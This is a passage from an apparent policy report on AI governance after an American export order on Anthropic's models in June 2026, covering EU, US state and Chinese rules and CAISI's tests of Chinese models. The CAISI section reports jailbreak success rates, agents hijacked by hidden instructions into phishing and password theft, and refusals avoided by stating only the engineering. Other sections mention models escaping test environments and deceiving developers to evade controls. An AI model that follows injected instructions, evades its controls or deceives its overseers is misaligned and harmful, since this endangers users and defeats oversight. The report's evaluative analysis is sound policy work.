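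Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the words "trusted partners", but everyone on the approved list was American. Adding allies to the list would give their defenders their tools back. It could also make foreign testers less frank, because a government that could be removed from the list would have a reason not to publish embarrassing findings about an American model.

### Home-grown and Chinese alternatives

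The order encouraged governments that already wanted their own AI. The European Commission said that American controls should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*), and French politicians called for more support for Mistral. In Britain, a group of companies including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

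It is harder to tell how much new demand the order created. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, but they can't have started all of these in three weeks. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the Snowden leaks appeared in 2013, compares the reaction to the order with the reaction to the leaks. Most of the plans for a separate European network came to nothing, so the comparison also suggests caution. A European frontier model would be harder to build than a network. DW cites an estimate by the German economist Clemens Fuest that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States 75%.

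Chinese open-weight models are a quicker substitute, and no government can switch off downloaded copies. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. It expects American restrictions to encourage wider use of Chinese models, though it has no figures on users who switched because of the June order.

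If many do switch, the order could make AI use less safe. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Fable 5, which no developer can do with copies that people run themselves.

### A stricter rule or a national advantage

The June order was a security control, which restricts who may have a product, whereas ordinary safety rules specify how a company must make or test it. The 1990s export rules on encryption were also security controls, but they let foreigners have a weakened version, while the June order took both models away altogether.

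On one interpretation, rivalry led a deregulating government to impose its strictest control yet. Ten days before the letter, President Trump's order on voluntary testing had ruled out compulsory licensing. His commerce secretary then demanded a licence anyway, out of fear that hostile intelligence services might exploit Fable 5. The control kept a leading American company's best model off the market for nearly three weeks, a delay that a government interested only in speed would probably not have accepted.

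Some people suspected that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the order smacked of a vendetta even if the security concern was real. But on 26 June OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners at the government's request, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) and Mayer Brown describe. A grudge against Anthropic can't explain the limits on OpenAI's model, though it may explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

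The order was strict, but it was a poor standard because Lutnick published no threshold, so other developers could not tell which weaknesses would get a model banned. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that banning every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards would stop nearly all releases, because no developer knows how to make safeguards that resist every attempt to bypass them.

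What Anthropic offered in return may last longer than the order. It promised the American government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale scores four things:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
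- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the Amazon report would score low on the first of these. A shared scale might have let the two sides settle that in a few days. But the scale is voluntary, and the companies drafting it have an interest in how it scores their products.

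The order is also weak evidence that rivalry makes developers more careful. It restricted a finished model, whereas the precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model slow development. Chatham House points out that holding a model back just before or after release does not slow work at the frontier, and Anthropic could keep building Fable 5's successors throughout June. A government that wants to win a race can accept such a control much more easily than a limit on training.

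The other interpretation is that the order protected American secrecy and advantage, and left fewer people able to find faults. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Giving defenders a head start can be a sensible precaution, and Project Glasswing rests on the same idea. But the order restricted access by nationality. According to a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this did nothing to stop an American cybercriminal and locked out French or British specialists who protect critical infrastructure.

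Semafor reported that American officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to organizations too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telephone company. That concern could justify checking foreign partners one by one, but it does not explain why the White House refused an exemption for Britain, whose institute was already helping to test the model. But the government let Fable 5 go back on sale worldwide on 1 July, which it would not have done if it were determined to keep the best AI at home.

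Fear of China and Russia is probably the main reason the US issued the order, but it can't explain why the order was so broad. A control aimed at hostile intelligence services could have exempted allied testers from the first day.

### Foreign access since July

Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 immediately and to Mythos 5 more slowly. Techzine reports that Project Glasswing has grown to about 200 organizations, including NATO and ENISA. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence.

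Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to Britain's institute to test beforehand. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' finding that comparable American organizations got access, and that the institute had never before been denied a major model before launch. ENISA did not have the new version either. The June order was no longer in force, and Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

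British officials feared that more American companies would turn protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, predicted more protectionism because, he said, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent and said the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. If so, excluding it deprives Anthropic's customers in every country of some of the best testing available.

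The British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month, before its public release, the British government told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). ENISA received the same model, along with an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity (Newman (2026), *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). Both companies are subject to US policy, so that policy alone cannot explain why OpenAI shared its newest model with European testers in September and Anthropic did not.

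## European and American AI rules under competitive pressure

The June export order restricted access to two models, but the broader rules on how companies build, test and document AI were loosened in some places and tightened in others in 2025 and 2026. The European Union postponed part of its AI Act and the Trump administration tried to remove state laws, usually citing competitiveness. Meanwhile, California and New York passed laws on frontier models, and officials in both states now want stricter ones.

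### What the AI Act and its code require

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by how much harm it could do. It bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses credit. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and let a person oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it meets the requirements. These duties depend on what the system is for, so they can apply even to a very simple model.

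Frontier models fall under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold in the California and New York laws is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

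The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, each developer writes a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that limit. The developer also sends the AI Office a report on each new model and, in many cases, brings in outside testers. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

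### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
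| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Developers' duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency duties, such as disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to enforce the frontier-model rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

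The often-quoted 16-month delay applies only to stand-alone systems. AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery got a 12-month delay. National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause, and some of its changes made the Act stricter. It added new bans, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists among the main changes, and it gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August, as Data Protection Report (2026) explains, although some member states had not yet set up those authorities.

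Europe kept the dates for its frontier-model duties, which fits a motive of easing the burden on domestic companies better than one of winning a race to build the best AI. Europe has few frontier developers, so those duties mostly burden American companies. The high-risk rules burden European banks, manufacturers and software firms, which have more influence over European governments.

### Why Europe delayed

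Missing technical standards are the best-documented cause of the delay. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a company needs a standard to know what to measure and how. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards in 2025 but did not. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, cites the missing standards, unfinished guidelines and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay.

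The Commission originally proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems start six months after it confirmed that standards or a substitute were available, and no later than 2 December 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The final law kept the December 2027 date but dropped the condition, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the missing standards alone don't justify a fixed date.

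Cost was also a stated reason. The Commission estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

The American government's pressure on Europe is well documented, but its effect is less clear. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth, but does not estimate how much each mattered. People who credit Washington with the delay infer this from the timing, which the late standards and the companies' lobbying could explain equally well.

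France and Germany were already using competitiveness to argue for weaker rules on frontier models when the EU was negotiating the Act, according to Chatham House. European officials can worry about falling behind and also about competition weakening standards. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's statement to a United Nations meeting in early July 2026 warned against a race to the bottom. The EU published the Omnibus less than three weeks later.

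### Washington moves from deregulation to voluntary access

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. In July, his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which directed agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. Although the administration wanted fewer duties for developers, it still wanted to know what their models could do, so the plan also called for research into how models work and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

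In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, arguing that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries. Abiri calls this belief the regulation sacrifice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order's two main tools are a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws and a provision that makes states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

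The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Under the order, officials are to write classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Pillsbury. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* specifies that developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", which may be some time before public release.

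Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days except to identify covered models. The order is also narrow, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The June order fits a shift that ORF Middle East described after the 2025 Paris summit. It argued that rivalry between the United States and China was moving attention from AI safety, which concerns harm from systems that go wrong, to AI security, which concerns harm from attackers.

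Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* links the withdrawal to concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness. One draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30, according to the aggregator Particle News, a weak source for a widely repeated figure.

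The order is a loosening only in comparison with the draft, since the federal government still asks more of developers than it did a month earlier. According to King & Spalding, Senator Bernie Sanders objected that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Three days after signing the order, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that imposes such limits for safety reasons could therefore lose business.

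### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their precautions, makes them publish the evidence, and gives the government ways to check it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This reporting duty is unusual because a law about products would not normally cover a model that a company never sells.

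*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed. A year earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace much of the legislature's bill with California's text. Legislators accepted most of the change but won back a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). After an amendment in March 2026, the two states require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than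 $1 billion in damage.

The privacy association IAPP calls this alignment a "Sacramento Effect". New York copied a law that was weaker than its own bill but stronger than no law, so this was not a simple race to the top or the bottom. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Both governors have moved towards stricter rules since the summer, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. In September Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The results appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).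 They propose:

- safety standards set by the state instead of the companies
- independent testing during training as well as before release
- state power to order an emergency shutdown
- state power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors

These recommendations are not yet law, though Newsom has signed two bills that set up a system of independent AI auditors. California has also sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In New York, Hochul has announced a centre to test frontier systems (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits and might limit developers' computing power (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

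California tightened its AI rules even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and so has more to lose than any other state if strict rules slow its companies down. This may be partly because a governor is accountable to residents who could be harmed but is not responsible for national defence.

### Incident reporting in four versions

California and New York have the same basic definition of a "critical safety incident". KPMG (2026) lists examples: someone gains access to a model's parameters and people die or are injured as a result, a catastrophic risk becomes real, or a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes violations of fundamental rights.

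| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
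| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Department of Financial Services, or a public safety agency in urgent cases | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | No duty to report | Treasury clearinghouse, for software flaws that companies choose to share | None |

The two states' reporting periods also start at different times. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose a company finds good evidence on 1 March that its model helped cause a deadly attack, and confirms it on 20 March. The company would have to report to New York by 4 March, but could wait until 4 April to report to California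 unless more people were in imminent danger.

A company that operates in both states will probably build one reporting process around the shorter deadline. The shared definition may still miss many incidents. A developer may not have to report a model that escapes from a test if nobody gets hurt, which helps explain why California's experts want to widen the reporting duty. The public will also learn little from the reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2028.

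### Where federal pre-emption stands

In March 2026, following the December order, the White House published a legislative framework that asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would pre-empt, or override, some state AI laws where the two conflict. Neither is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law without Congress. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule.

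The campaign may have had more effect on Colorado, which passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The fuller bill introduced in July resembles SB 53, with published frameworks and incident reports, but would also have a new Commerce Department official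 license outside organizations to check developers' work (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would probably have blocked much of what California proposed in November. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", in which federal law overrides only those state laws that are weaker than it. In Vogel's account, the federal car-exhaust rules worked much the same way for California. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but President Trump can veto whatever they pass.

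### Signs of a Brussels effect

European AI rules could spread through a "Brussels effect", in which other governments copy them or companies apply them everywhere. Chatham House finds that this has yet to happen, and that many likely imitators have turned to lighter rules or to closer ties with the United States or China. Far more governments copied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Chatham House's verdict is slightly too strong, because South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in putting special duties on "high-impact" uses and very large models, though its fines are tiny by European standards.

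Most of the big developers signed the Code of Practice. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code does not prove that a company changed its behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks in 2023 or 2024, before the code existed, and its drafters borrowed from them. The code may matter more for discouraging companies from weakening their safeguards, since a signatory that drops a precaution now has to explain the change to a regulator.

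Companies can vary features by region more easily than they can vary testing, and xAI varied the features of its chatbot Grok. In January 2026 Grok produced many sexualized images of real people, and regulators in Europe, Britain and Asia responded. X, the social network where many of the images appeared, said it would stop all users worldwide from using Grok's account there to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But it blocked the generation of similar images only in countries where they were illegal. The EU can claim some credit for the worldwide change, though several other governments had acted at the same time.

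Companies have also withheld products from Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that can process images from the EU, and Apple delayed its main AI features there until 2025. Both decisions predate the frontier-model rules. Apple blamed the EU's competition law for digital platforms, while Meta complained of unpredictable regulation when its main dispute was over data protection. These cases show that a developer will sometimes keep a product out of a large, rich market for a while, which weakens one of Bradford's conditions, but they are not evidence about the AI Act's safety duties.

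### How much of the loosening China explains

Rivalry with China best explains why the June order is weaker than the version Trump postponed amid worries about competitiveness. The government's period of access may have shrunk by two-thirds. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since waiting before release is a precaution that slows developers down. But American companies also compete with each other, and an executive who wants to launch before a domestic competitor has good reason to cite the rivalry with China.

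Rivalry partly explains the Action Plan and the December order, since officials justified both by the need to win a race. However, the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order before the 2024 election, partly on ideological grounds, and companies would dislike fifty different sets of state rules even without Chinese competition. Domestic lobbying was the main reason SB 53 was weakened.

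Fear of falling behind contributed to the European delay, but rivalry with China explains little of it. Software that screens job applicants has no obvious bearing on who builds the most powerful AI. Europe trails the United States as well as China, and the companies that European firms most fear losing to are often American.

### Whether lighter rules are less safe

Defenders argue that these changes cut costs without reducing safety. CMS describes the aim of the European proposal as "practical optimisation", not deregulation, and AKOS notes that the Act keeps its risk-based approach. Without standards, companies would have paid consultants to guess what the law required, and some of that work would have been useless once the standards came out.

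Compliance also burdens some companies more than others. In 2021 the Commission estimated that it would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value. According to the study behind that figure, a company without a quality-management system would pay another €193,000–330,000 to set one up. That expense would be minor for a bank but might make a start-up give up.

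A similar argument for the federal government's approach is that cooperation finds more faults than compulsion. Voluntary testing led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent within a day. But because testing was voluntary, Anthropic was also able to release Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's institute.

The argument is most convincing for the European delay, because the EU kept the frontier duties and the high-risk duties still have a start date. But until December 2027, a company can sell software that unfairly rejects older job applicants without first showing that the software meets the Act's requirements. An applicant can still sue under discrimination or data protection law if she finds out why she was rejected. The argument is weaker for Colorado, which removed testing requirements rather than postponing them.

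## China's AI safety rules, models and new international organization

Since 2023, companies in China have had to test most chatbots and register them with the government before offering them to the public. Neither American nor European law requires companies to register an ordinary chatbot before launching it. But the Chinese test mainly concerns what a chatbot says, especially about politics. It reveals little about the dangers that the British and American institutes look for, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and it doesn't cover models that Chinese companies publish for people abroad to download.

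### What a chatbot has to pass

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Companies must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion, as nearly any chatbot could, and register the service with the CAC. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

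A 2024 technical document, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, spells out the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The company has to write three sets of questions:

- at least 2,000 that cover all 31 risks. The company puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
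- at least 500 that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.
- at least 500 on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history and the political system, that the model should answer. It may refuse no more than 5%.

The last set prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. CAC officials also ask the model their own questions. Enforcement continues after launch. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products.

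The CAC's first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, required output to be true and accurate and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. The final version softened the accuracy requirement, dropped the deadline and exempted research. Rivalry probably contributed to the loosening, because Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time. A weak economy and objections from Chinese companies and scholars probably did too.

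### New rules in 2025 and 2026

China's labelling rules have become stricter. Since September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months. Europe's requirement that developers mark AI-generated content took effect 15 months later.

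In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate a human companion. Under the draft, a person would have to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide, and after two hours the chatbot would have to remind the user to take a break. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, but gives developers no specific new safety duties. The State Council, China's cabinet, had listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

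The proposal most relevant to other countries came on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the ministries would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. They would exempt anything a developer has already released as open source. They also say that using a model over the internet is not an export, the opposite of Lutnick's position in his June order on Claude. The consultation closed on 15 November.

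The proposal exempts open releases, which are the main way Chinese models reach foreigners. As drafted, it would do more to keep Chinese hacking tools from rivals than to keep dangerous models from criminals.

### Voluntary frameworks and the bodies that test

China's compulsory assessment covers political censorship thoroughly and partly covers misuse and accidents. It leaves the most dangerous kinds of misuse, and loss of control, in which a model evades its operators' instructions, mostly to voluntary documents. These are separate problems. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests may still explain how to break into a bank, and one that refuses both may still delete a customer's files by mistake.

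China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The second version covers loss of human control, the use of AI to help make weapons, and the risks of open-source models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, had also signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to define which risks it would consider intolerable.

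The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for risks such as hacking, biological weapons, manipulation and self-replication. No Chinese law requires a company to use it.

The gap between the binding and voluntary rules is consistent with a difference in who bears the harm. An embarrassing answer about the Communist Party causes trouble for officials in Beijing, who test for such answers before launch, while the victims are abroad if someone uses a downloaded Chinese model to rob a foreign bank.

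The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is a network that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a government research academy. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, though China has no single institute like Britain's. So far the association has mostly represented China in discussions with foreign experts, while its members do the testing under their own names. The association cannot block a release. The CAC can, but it does not publish its results.

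### What the American centre found

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump instructed CAISI, the American testing centre, to evaluate Chinese frontier models. In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in hacking and software engineering than the best DeepSeek model.

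DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. These results suggest that heavy political controls don't make a model hard to misuse. CAISI found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On politically sensitive questions, the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

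Later evaluations found smaller gaps in ability and more varied safeguards.

| Chinese model | Published | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best American models | No results given |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to an American model released 6 months earlier, or 4 months earlier for hacking | Refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused to build an attack |
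| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, far below the best American models | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

GLM-5.2 was the first of these Chinese models to do well on some safety measures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Against a system that invented new attacks, it held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models but more than American ones.

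Openly malicious hacking requests to the model usually failed, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten technical tasks in which CAISI asked it to turn a known flaw into a working attack. A criminal could therefore avoid a refusal by leaving out the purpose and describing only the engineering.

The British institute joined the Kimi K3 evaluation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished six and seven attempts in ten. The network had no active defenders, so real companies should be harder to attack. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control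 of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

### Whether to trust a rival's test

There are good reasons to be suspicious of CAISI's reports on Chinese models. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI publishes detailed accounts of Chinese models' faults but usually reports faults in American models to their developers. The public record will therefore contain more Chinese faults than American ones, even if both countries' models are equally faulty.

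CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its online service. In the safeguard tests, the American models had all their usual filters. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal could do with each product, since a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude. It does not measure how safe Z.ai's own service is, and CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results.

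CAISI's methods are otherwise fairly reassuring. It chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that the model was working properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics problems, it used Z.ai's recommended instructions, which raised the scores by 5–10%. It also reported results that an American official would not have wanted, such as DeepSeek V4 being cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

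In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. In CAISI (2026), it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test that no developer could have practised on, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

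To combine such results, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, its chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts θ to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The models were nearly equal in science but far apart in hacking, a difference lost in the single score.

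Even CAISI's own scores vary with the details of testing. It first scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the browser test, but its joint report with Britain two weeks later gave 24%. That difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model, which scored 57%.

UK AISI and private researchers provide a better check on CAISI's estimates than CAISI's description of its own methods. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, CAISI estimated a gap of about four months, while the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). CAISI would probably not have given the smaller estimate if it were exaggerating America's lead.

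Old results can still mislead. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, but that figure came from models released in 2025. A month later CAISI published much better results for GLM-5.2, though that model is from a different company. CAISI has since become less useful as a check, because NIST's list of its publications includes no evaluation of a Chinese model after GLM-5.3.

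### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

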